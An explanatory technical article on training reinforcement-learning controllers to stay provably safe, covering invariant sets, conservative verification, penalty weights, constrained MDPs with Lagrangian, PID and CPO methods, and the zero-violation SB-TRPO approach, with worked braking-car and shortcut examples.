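# Training neural controllers by reinforcement learning to stay provably inside a safe region

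## What it means for a learned controller to stay in a safe zone

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and an algorithm adjusts it to increase that reward. Researchers use this method to train neural networks that fly quadrotors, steer cars and dock simulated spacecraft. In tasks like these, a single bad action can wreck a machine or injure someone, and a controller with a high average reward may still take such an action. Some researchers therefore combine machine learning with control theory to try to prove mathematically that the controller never takes its system into a dangerous state.

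*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes control theory as starting with a model of the system and deriving guarantees for known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning starts with data instead, which makes it adaptable but leaves it without those guarantees. Much of the vocabulary below comes from control theory, and authors sometimes use different words for the same thing.

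### The controller and its system

The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car heading towards a wall, distance and speed will do. The *action* is whatever the controller sets, here the acceleration. The *controller* (reinforcement learning texts say "policy") is the function that maps the observed state to an action, and the *dynamics* are the rule that produces the next state:

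$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at control step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is everything the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. A digital controller typically picks an action, holds it for a fraction of a second, then picks the next one.

Substituting the controller $u_k = \pi(x_k)$ into the dynamics gives a single process over time, called the *closed loop*. Safety is a property of this loop, not of the network alone, since the same network might stop a light car in time but not a loaded van.

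Training concerns a different quantity. The aim in reinforcement learning, as Murphy (2024) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and one common family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, changes those weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x_t)\right]$$

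where $J$ is the expected total reward and $R_t$ scores how well things went for the action at time $t$. During training the network outputs probabilities over actions and the algorithm samples from them. As *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains the formula, actions with a positive $R_t$ become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Repeat this over many trials and the average climbs.

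A controller's average reward can rise while the controller remains dangerous. Suppose driving faster earns 10 extra points on every trip, a crash loses 1,000, and the faster style crashes once in 200 trips. Crashes then subtract an average of 5 points per trip, which leaves the faster style 5 points ahead, so training favours it. A larger penalty would reverse this result, but training would still be optimising an average. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising a reward empirically gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

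### Safe now, and able to stay safe

For example, a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It cannot steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Under full braking, it needs 4 seconds and 20²/(2·5) = 40 m to stop.

If the wall is instead 30 m away, the car has not crashed yet, and a sensor that measured only distance would detect no problem. But even under full braking, the car reaches the wall after two seconds, still moving at 10 m/s, and any gentler braking gets it there sooner and faster. To avoid the crash, the car had to start braking fully at least half a second earlier, when it was 10 m farther back.

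To find all the states from which the car can still stop, write $d$ for the distance to the wall, $v$ for the speed towards it and $u$ for the acceleration, which cannot go below −5. Define a margin

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \cdot 5}$$

While the car approaches, $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ changes at rate $u$, so the margin changes at rate $-v(1 + u/5)$, which is never positive. Full braking holds the margin constant, and anything gentler reduces it. Once the car stops, $v$ is zero and the margin equals the distance left. The car can therefore stop before the wall only if its margin is zero or more, and full braking is then enough. At 30 m and 20 m/s the margin is −10 m, so the car cannot stop in time.

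So an approaching car is recoverable exactly when its distance is at least $v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$. This minimum distance grows with the square of the speed, from 10 m at 10 m/s to 90 m at 30 m/s. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, derives the same boundary for a robot with any acceleration limit.

The *safe set* contains the states that currently break no safety rule, which for the car means every state on the near side of the wall. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which at least one choice of actions keeps the system in the safe set from then on. Derajić calls the recoverable set the "maximal safe set", and it is called the "viability kernel" in viability theory. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the first set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set"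 for something stricter. States that are in the safe set but from which a violation can no longer be avoided are called "inevitable collision states" in robotics and "irrecoverable" states in *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023).

The gap between the sets matters in practice. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Even thousands of feet up, the aircraft could be saved only if it had more height than the pull-up would use.

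### Invariance, and the induction behind it

The recoverable set depends on the car, its brakes and the wall, not on the controller. A controller that never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so at that speed it will crash if it is 60 m from the wall, even though one that braked harder would stop in time.

An *invariant set* for a particular controller is a part of the safe set that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. For the gentle braker, the states with $d \geq v^2/(2 \cdot 2.5)$ form an invariant set, which is smaller than the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the existence, size and shape of such a set depend on the controller, and that invariance has no meaning without one. The recoverable set is the largest set that some controller could make invariant.

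Invariance is useful because it lets us prove safety at all future steps by checking a condition on a single step. Suppose $S$ is a subset of the safe set and, for every state $x$ in $S$ and every disturbance $w$ that the model allows, the next state $f(x, \pi(x), w)$ is also in $S$. If the system starts in $S$, then by induction it stays in $S$ at every later step, and since $S$ lies within the safe set, it never breaks a safety rule. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) states the continuous-time version as a short lemma. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same induction with a condition on actions. An action passes only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one action that also passes.

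That condition is a real constraint when the controller acts at intervals. Suppose the car decides every half second and is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which is inside the recoverable set with 5 m to spare. If it holds its speed for one interval, it will be 35 m from the wall and outside the set. The check therefore has to reject that action now, about two seconds before the car would hit the wall. A complete proof also has to cover the motion between decisions, because a system can enter and leave a forbidden region between samples.

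### A fixed number of steps, or all time

Many proofs cover only a limited future. The *verified horizon* is the number of control steps for which safety is proved from every starting state considered. A correct proof can still mislead a reader who assumes that safety continues past this horizon. For example, after one second of full braking from 30 m, the car that cannot stop in time is still 12.5 m from the wall, moving at 15 m/s. A one-second safety proof would succeed from that starting state even though a crash is unavoidable.

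A finite calculation can nevertheless settle the infinite question if it ends in the right place. Hobbs and colleagues describe trajectories that finish in a set already known to be invariant. For a ground vehicle this can be standing still somewhere safe, and for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, a holding circle. Kresse and colleagues use another route. They compute all the states the closed loop can reach, step by step, until one step adds nothing that the previous step did not already contain. From there the induction takes over and the horizon becomes infinite. On a spacecraft docking task this took more than 850 steps, whereas the original competition version of the task asked for 40. (Their proof treats a run as finished once the craft safely enters the goal region, so "all time" there means until arrival.)

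### Checks that err on one side

The exact set of states a system can reach is rarely available. Kresse and colleagues note that computing it is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, meaning no algorithm can do it for all such systems. Verifiers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some it cannot.

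In the car example, if the speed is 20 m/s, give or take 1 m/s, and the braking is between 4.5 and 5 m/s², the car stops within 36.1 m to 49 m. A cruder calculation might give a range of 35 m to 52 m. That range proves that the car stops before a wall 55 m away. It doesn't prove this for a wall at 50 m, although the car would always stop in time, or for a wall at 45 m, which the car may hit. A failed proof therefore doesn't show whether the car can crash.

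This kind of check is *sound*, meaning it never passes an unsafe controller, though it may fail to confirm a safe one. The drawback is *conservatism*, the performance lost when a method forbids safe actions or states. Here the driver would have to keep 52 m clear when 49 m would be enough.

Kresse and colleagues trained a controller to drive a simulated car between obstacles, and all 1,000 of their test runs were safe. Their verifier still found that the computed reachable set overlapped the unsafe set at the third time step. The overlap might reflect a rare real failure or only imprecision in the calculation. More runs would not have quickly shown which, since 1,000 safe runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is around one in a billion flight hours. Supporting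 that figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of flying without a failure.

### Three grades of assurance

Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three levels, and most of the field uses some version of their scheme. The safety rule has the form $c(x, u, w) \leq 0$, so a positive value of $c$ is a violation.

The weakest grade is *soft*. Training discourages violations by penalizing them or limiting their expected total, but any single run may still contain one.

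The middle grade is *probabilistic*, meaning that the rule holds with probability at least $p$. Brunke and colleagues apply this probability to each time step, while *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study with humanoid and flying robots, considers the stronger requirement that the whole trajectory stay in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The difference can be large. If a controller is safe with probability 0.999 at each step and failures are independent, its chance of getting through 1,000 steps (100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second) without a violation is only about 37%.

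The strongest grade, *hard*, requires a proof that no violation occurs in any covered case, given a stated model of the system. For some rules, a weaker grade is unlikely to be enough. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of torque limits on a robot, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage.

The grade and horizon of a guarantee are separate, and a claim can be modest on both. For instance, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some controller keeps it safe with high probability for a finite number of steps. Guarantees also differ in when they begin. Krasowski and colleagues reserve "provably safe" for methods whose guarantees hold both during and after training, as a robot learning on real hardware requires. If a network is trained in simulation,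 crashes there are acceptable as long as the proof comes before deployment.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, though it notes that they require accurate models and a tolerance for conservatism. It considers soft constraints adequate for simulated exploration and for limits that express a preference, such as a speed limit that can be slightly exceeded.

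### Verifiable, legible, and relative to a model

A controller is *verifiable* if it is feasible to prove that it keeps the system safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems in general, calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a controller, these are the dynamics with their disturbances, the safe set, and a sound procedure for proving that the system stays in that set under those dynamics. The claim being proved must also specify the starting states. The verifier must be able to bound the network's outputs over whole regions of states, because testing individual states cannot cover a continuum.

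A controller is *legible* at runtime if a person or a simple monitor can read its safety status from the current state. The braking car is legible because a monitor can measure distance and speed, compute $d - v^2/10$, and check the sign. In general, legibility requires a function of the state that is quick to compute, uses only quantities the sensors supply, and has a sign that separates the states inside an invariant set from those outside. For cases where no such function exists, Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating an emergency manoeuvre from the current state and checking whether it ends safely. These forecasts grow more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer.

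A proof that covers every run from one starting region may not provide a simple value for a monitor to check. A network trained to output a safety score does provide one, but nobody has proved it correct. Exact formulas for the recoverable set are rare beyond toy examples, and the standard numerical method for computing it stores values on a grid over all states. According to Derajić, this typically limits the method to five or six state variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes.

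All of these proofs hold only for a model of the system. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions built into the problem's formulation, and Hobbs and colleagues add that a large enough gap between the model and the machine invalidates those guarantees. The proof for the braking car assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only half as much, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, still satisfies the formula but hits the wall at 14 m/s even under full braking.

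## Writing the safety limit into the learning objective

The simplest way to make a learned controller safer is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever something unsafe happens. Let $C(x,u)$ be the cost of taking action $u$ in state $x$, for example 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The training algorithm then maximises the expected total of

$$r(x,u) - w\,C(x,u)$$

where the designer fixes the weight $w$ in advance. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this modified reward. The hard part is choosing $w$.

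For example, suppose a car can reach its destination by a long road that is always safe, or by a shortcut that adds 10 to the reward of a trip but ends in a crash 1% of the time. With a penalty of $w$ per crash, the shortcut is worth $10 - 0.01w$ more than the long road on average. The best controller therefore takes the shortcut on every trip if $w$ is below 1,000 and never takes it if $w$ is above 1,000. A designer who sets the penalty at 500, thinking it severe, still gets an average of one crash per 100 trips, the same as with no penalty.

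The threshold of 1,000 is the gain from the shortcut divided by its crash probability. If the shortcut crashed only once in 1,000 trips, the threshold would be 10,000. So the designer needs to know the probability of a crash, which is usually unknown before training. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) write that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation connects a weight to the trained controller's cost.

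In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs outside a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty weight was 1, and when the weight was raised to 5 it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

Published reward functions for self-driving cars show how far off a hand-picked weight can be. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested nine of them, including one from work on a racing game. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking place. Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before each function would score driving below staying parked. Even under the strictest function,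 the car could crash about 2,000 times as often per kilometre as they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error.

One argument for low weights is that early in training, when the car still crashes often, a heavy penalty can make standing still the best-scoring behaviour, and learning gets stuck there. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight and raising it as the driving improves.

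### A budget for unsafe events

The alternative is to specify the limit and have the algorithm find the weight. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. It keeps reward and cost apart:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(x_t,u_t)\right]$$

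Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later events count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a crash at the start.

Suppose the car is limited to 0.005 expected crashes per trip, ignoring the discount. Taking the shortcut with probability $p$ increases its expected reward by $10p$ and results in $0.01p$ expected crashes. The limit requires $p \le 0.5$, and since reward grows with $p$, the best controller takes the shortcut half the time.

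This controller crashes as often as its limit allows. A fleet making a million trips would crash about 5,000 times, and a more careful controller would score worse, because it would earn less reward and get no credit for the crashes it avoided. Training pushes a controller to its limit in this way whenever more risk brings more reward. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve algorithms, and many of the trained controllers ended within a point or two of the cost budget of 25.

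The example also shows that the best controller may have to act at random. A car that always makes the same choice crashes either twice as often as the budget allows or not at all. Without a constraint, at least one of the best controllers is always non-random. But Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that constrained problems often need random controllers.

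### The multiplier as a price

To solve a constrained problem, one can turn it back into a penalised one with an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For the shortcut this is $10p - \lambda(0.01p - 0.005)$. The best choice is $p = 1$ when $\lambda$ is below 1,000, with value $10 - 0.005\lambda$, and $p = 0$ when $\lambda$ is above 1,000, with value $0.005\lambda$. Each of these values is an upper limit on the extra reward that a controller within the budget can earn. The lowest limit, 5, occurs at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and equals the extra reward that the coin-tossing controller earns.

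Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the reward gained per unit of extra crash budget. Raising the budget from 0.005 to 0.006 crashes would let the car take the shortcut 60% of the time and earn 1 more, or 1,000 per expected crash. But with a penalty of 1,000 per crash, every value of $p$ gives the same total, so knowing the right penalty doesn't tell us which controller to use.

In general, the lowest upper limit can lie above the best achievable reward, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues proved that for CMDPs the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one controller keeps its expected cost strictly below the budget (*Slater's condition*). They describe a controller by how often it visits each combination of state and action. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two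 controllers' frequencies belongs to some controller. The problem is therefore convex in the frequencies, though not in the weights of a neural network. For a small system with a known model, a linear program can find the best frequencies directly.

For neural networks the result holds approximately. If the network can imitate any controller to within an error $\epsilon$, the loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But Paternain and colleagues concede that typical networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. With a single bell curve over steering angles, a network could not choose randomly between the two roads in the shortcut example, because a curve centred between them would mostly steer the car into whatever separates them. The result also depends on knowing that the dynamics are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for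 Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability can take any value in an interval, and the gap disappears only when the interval shrinks to a point.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method searches for the controller and the multiplier together. In each round, the algorithm runs the current controller and estimates its expected cost. It then changes the network's weights to increase $J - \lambda J_C$, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. Finally it updates the penalty itself:

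$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\, e_k\big), \qquad e_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$$

The excess $e_k$ is positive when the controller is over budget, so the penalty rises. When the controller is under budget, the penalty falls, but never below zero. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

Suppose the car starts with $\lambda = 50$ and $\eta = 20{,}000$, and training finds the best controller for the current penalty in every round. At first the car always takes the shortcut, which exceeds its budget by 0.005 expected crashes, so the penalty rises by 100 per round. After ten rounds the penalty reaches 1,050 and the car switches to the long road. Expected crashes fall to zero, the penalty drops to 950, and the car goes back to the shortcut. It alternates forever. Averaged over the rounds, the car takes the shortcut half the time, as it should, but no single round produces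 the right controller. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest network gets a controller that either crashes once in 100 trips or never uses the shortcut.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this is a general problem. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place. No fixed weights single out the right behaviour, and the multipliers keep switching the robot between extremes. The researchers nevertheless prove that the long-run average meets every requirement with probability one, and that the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible. The theorem assumes that some controller meets the requirements with a margin, that no single reward differs from its requirement by more than $B$, and that the estimates driving the updates are unbiased.

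To keep this guarantee after training, they feed the multiplier to the controller as an additional input and continue updating it during operation. If the car's update uses actual crashes, each trip without a crash would lower the penalty by $0.005\eta$ and each crash would raise it by $0.995\eta$, so 199 crash-free trips would cancel one crash. After enough trips without a crash, the penalty would be so low that the car would return to the shortcut.

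An earlier theorem by Paternain and colleagues gives an upper bound on the number of rounds needed to bring the value of the penalised problem close to the optimum. It assumes that in each round the learning algorithm gets within a fixed error of the best controller for the current penalty. This assumption is hard to check for a large network. The theorem also concerns only the value, so it does not guarantee that the last controller is within budget.

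### Damping the oscillation

In practice, a network changes only a little in each round, which causes a second kind of oscillation. The penalty rises as long as the cost is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the budget. The penalty is then too strong, so the cost keeps falling and the controller gives up reward unnecessarily. The penalty also lags on the way down, so the cost goes over budget again.

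Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem from control engineering. The multiplier adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and badly tuned integral control produces exactly this pattern, with the two curves a quarter of a cycle apart. For a constraint that must hold with equality, and with training treated as continuous, the network's weights $\theta$ follow

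$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \eta\, e(\theta)\,\nabla e(\theta) = 0$$

This is the equation of a spring with friction. The matrix $A$ acts as the friction and depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The oscillations die out if $A$ is positive definite, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Proofs that the Lagrangian method converges have instead relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the controller. As Stooke and colleagues note, the controller can then exceed the safety limit for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

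Their remedy is a PID rule, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + e_k)$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\; J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})\big)$$

The integral term is the old rule. The proportional term responds to the current excess and vanishes as soon as the cost is back at the budget, so it acts like friction. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, even one that is still under budget. All three terms regulate the training process rather than steer the car.

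Stooke and colleagues tested four budgets on a simulated four-legged robot, and the proportional term damped the oscillations at all of them. Making the integral term react faster also removed the oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting. These findings are experimental, and Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work.

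Belouadah and colleagues continue this line of work. While the controller is over budget, their algorithm, CSPO, replaces the multiplier with

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\, e}{\lVert\nabla e\rVert^2 + \epsilon_0}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The correction acts immediately, without waiting for $\lambda$ to build up. It is strong where changing the network barely affects the cost and gentle where a small change affects it a lot. They prove that the modified problem has the same solutions as the original in terms of the standard first-order optimality conditions. That also means the trained controller still has every incentive to use up its budget.

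CSPO needs accurate estimates of how the cost responds to the network's weights, and Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become noisy when costs are sparse. Serious accidents are a sparse cost. If the car crashes at its budgeted rate of 0.005 per trip, a batch of 1,000 trips contains about five crashes, give or take two, so the estimated cost is easily off by 40%. The ordinary Lagrangian and PID updates depend on the same estimate.

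### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method is designed to meet the budget at the end of training. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to meet it after every update. This is difficult because the algorithm has data only from the current controller. An updated controller will visit different states, so predictions of its cost are reliable only if the update is small.

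CPO therefore searches within a *trust region*, a set of controllers that behave much like the current one. The prediction uses advantages. The reward advantage $A(x,u)$ is how much more total reward to expect from taking action $u$ in state $x$ than from following the current controller there, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. Each update solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,u)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(x,u)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

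The states come from runs of the current controller, and the actions come from the candidate $\pi$. The last condition defines the trust region using $\bar D_{KL}$, which measures how much the two controllers' action probabilities differ, averaged over those states.

For a network with thousands of weights, even this problem is too expensive, so CPO simplifies it. Let $g$ and $b$ be the gradients of the predicted reward and cost, and let the matrix $H$ describe how quickly the controller's behaviour changes as its weights change. The problem becomes

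$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad e_k + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current weights, and the linearised cost constraint is a plane that cuts through it. CPO takes the step with the highest predicted reward within the part of the ellipsoid on the permitted side of the plane. It computes the multiplier from scratch at each update, so penalties from earlier updates cannot build up. A final search shortens the step if the sampled data suggest that it would break one of the original conditions.

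Sometimes the controller is so far over budget that the whole ellipsoid lies on the wrong side. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

Recovery steps can teach the controller to avoid a useful state when it could have learned to act safely there. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) construct such a case, with a cost budget of zero, in *SB-TRPO*. Their own update requires only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward.

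If the update before simplification has a solution and CPO finds it exactly, the new controller satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new controller has in any state. So the theory permits some overspending at every update, and the amount can be large. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, and the bound becomes useless once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update with a full guarantee of staying within budget, but it takes steps that are too small to be practical. In the version they run, linearisation and sampling add errors that the formula does not cover.

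CPO did better in their experiments than this bound suggests. In the two simplest tasks, its cost followed the limit almost exactly, while a Lagrangian baseline's cost was often above or below it. They usually added to the cost a learned prediction of how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, which left a safety margin. Later comparisons have been less favourable. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, CPO averaged a cost of about 33 on one simulated car task with a limit of 25.

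### Why a limit on the average is not a safe region

Even a controller that meets its budget can have very bad individual trips. In the shortcut example, a trip that ends in a crash has a cost of 1, which is 200 times the budget, and every other trip has a cost of 0.

*Saute RL* (2022) reports the spread of costs for a simulated car that has to reach goals among hazards. With no constraint, the average cost during training was about 20, and 1% of runs had costs above 68. Two methods meant to control the average cost lowered it but made the worst runs slightly worse. With a PID-Lagrangian method, the average was about 14 and 1% of runs had costs above 83. With CPO, the figures were 17 and 73.

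One response is to constrain the high-cost tail directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adapts CPO's trust-region update to Value-at-Risk, a cost level that runs exceed only with a chosen small probability. This still allows some runs to exceed that level.

A budget for the average number of crashes can guarantee a low crash probability if the budget is small enough. If each crash counts as 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of at least one crash on a trip is at most the expected number of crashes. A car that actually meets a budget of 0.005 therefore has at least a 99.5% chance of completing any given trip without a crash. As with per-step guarantees, though, the risk adds up over many trips. A budget of 25 unsafe events per run gives no useful bound on the probability of at least one.

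The budget also does not define a region that the controller stays in. $J_C$ averages over starting states as well as over chance, so a controller can meet a budget of 0.005 by driving perfectly from 99.5% of starting states and crashing every time from the rest. The constraint does not identify which states those are, so it provides no invariant set for a proof by induction and no boundary for a monitor to check. If the cost counts only collisions, it is still zero for a car that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop in time. A value function that tracks the worst moment of a trajectory instead of the total cost can mark such states as unrecoverable.

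Wagner and colleagues reserve positive budgets for limits such as wear or battery use, and set the budget to zero for catastrophic failures. In the shortcut example, a zero budget makes the controller take the long road every time, which is what most people would want. But costs cannot be negative, so no controller can stay strictly below a zero budget. This violates Slater's condition, which the zero-gap theorem depends on.

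## What constrained learning achieves when no violation is allowed

A robot that works next to people should never hit anyone, and for such a robot a budget of a few collisions per run makes no sense. Wagner and colleagues write the *zero-cost problem* as

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big[\,C(x_t,u_t) > 0 \text{ for some } t\,\big] = 0$$

Costs are never negative, so the expected total cost is zero exactly when this probability is zero. The problem is therefore a CMDP with a budget of $d = 0$, and any of the algorithms above can be tried on it.

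The Lagrangian method works poorly with a zero budget. Costs are never negative, so the multiplier can never fall, and the outcome depends heavily on its initial value. The controller may stay unsafe if that value is low, or become too cautious and remain so if it is high.

### A benchmark with a budget of 25

Researchers usually test these methods with a positive budget instead. The most common test suite is Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it.

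In the navigation tasks, a small robot detects nearby objects with a simulated distance sensor. It must drive to a series of targets (Goal), push a box to them (Push), or circle quickly without leaving a permitted zone (Circle). According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the robot gains reward as it approaches a target, loses reward as it moves away, and gets a bonus on arrival. A run lasts 1,000 steps. Level 1 has eight hazards, which are areas the robot should not enter. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten fragile vases, and hitting a vase also counts as a violation.

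In the speed tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page sets the cost at 1 for each step above the limit and 0 otherwise. A budget of 25 lets the robot break the limit in 25 of the 1,000 steps in every run.

Ji and colleagues report average reward as a fraction of the reward earned by PPO, a popular learning algorithm that ignores costs, and average cost as a multiple of the budget. On the speed task for a four-legged "ant", the budget was 25 speeding steps per 1,000-step run. PPO had a cost score of 38.3, so the ant was speeding in about 958 steps. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, kept 54% of the reward and had a cost score of 0.22, or about five or six speeding steps per run. This is well within the budget but still fails if no violation is allowed.

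Wagner and colleagues therefore add two scores. The *safety probability* is the fraction of runs with no violations. The *safe reward* is the average reward over all runs, counting the reward of any run with a violation as 0.

### Requiring part of the possible cost reduction

With a budget of zero, CPO may never leave its recovery mode, which ignores reward and cuts the cost as far as possible. Wagner and colleagues' alternative, SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation), requires only part of that reduction. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest expected cost of any controller in the trust region around the current controller $\pi_k$. Each update solves

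$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

The *safety bias* $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the largest achievable cost reduction that each update must reach. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest cost in the trust region is 16, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the update must bring the cost down to 17 or less. Among the controllers that meet this condition, it picks the one with the highest reward. Some controller in the trust region always meets the condition, so SB-TRPO needs no recovery mode. With $\beta = 1$, the update must achieve the full reduction, and SB-TRPO becomes CPO.

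Wagner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot at a door that makes two decisions. It enters with probability $p$ and receives a reward of 1 if it does. Once inside, it takes a dangerous action with probability $q$ and a safe one otherwise. The best controller always enters and always acts safely. Ignoring the discount, the expected reward is $p$ and the expected cost is $pq$.

Suppose both probabilities start at 0.5, so the cost is 0.25, and the trust region allows a cost no lower than 0.18. The robot can lower its cost by acting more safely inside or by entering less often, and the fastest reduction does both. CPO ends up with $p \approx 0.45$ and $q \approx 0.40$. SB-TRPO with $\beta = 0.75$ only has to reduce the cost to about 0.20, which it can do with $p \approx 0.52$ and $q \approx 0.38$, so that the robot enters more often but acts more safely once inside.

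CPO never raises $p$. For any update that would raise it, the same update with $p$ unchanged has a lower cost and changes the controller less, so CPO selects that one instead. A robot that enters 30% of the time at the start of training can therefore never earn more than 30% of the best reward. $q$ shrinks but never reaches zero, because $\bar D_{KL}$ is infinite for any update that drops an action completely. CPO therefore never meets the zero budget and stays in recovery mode.

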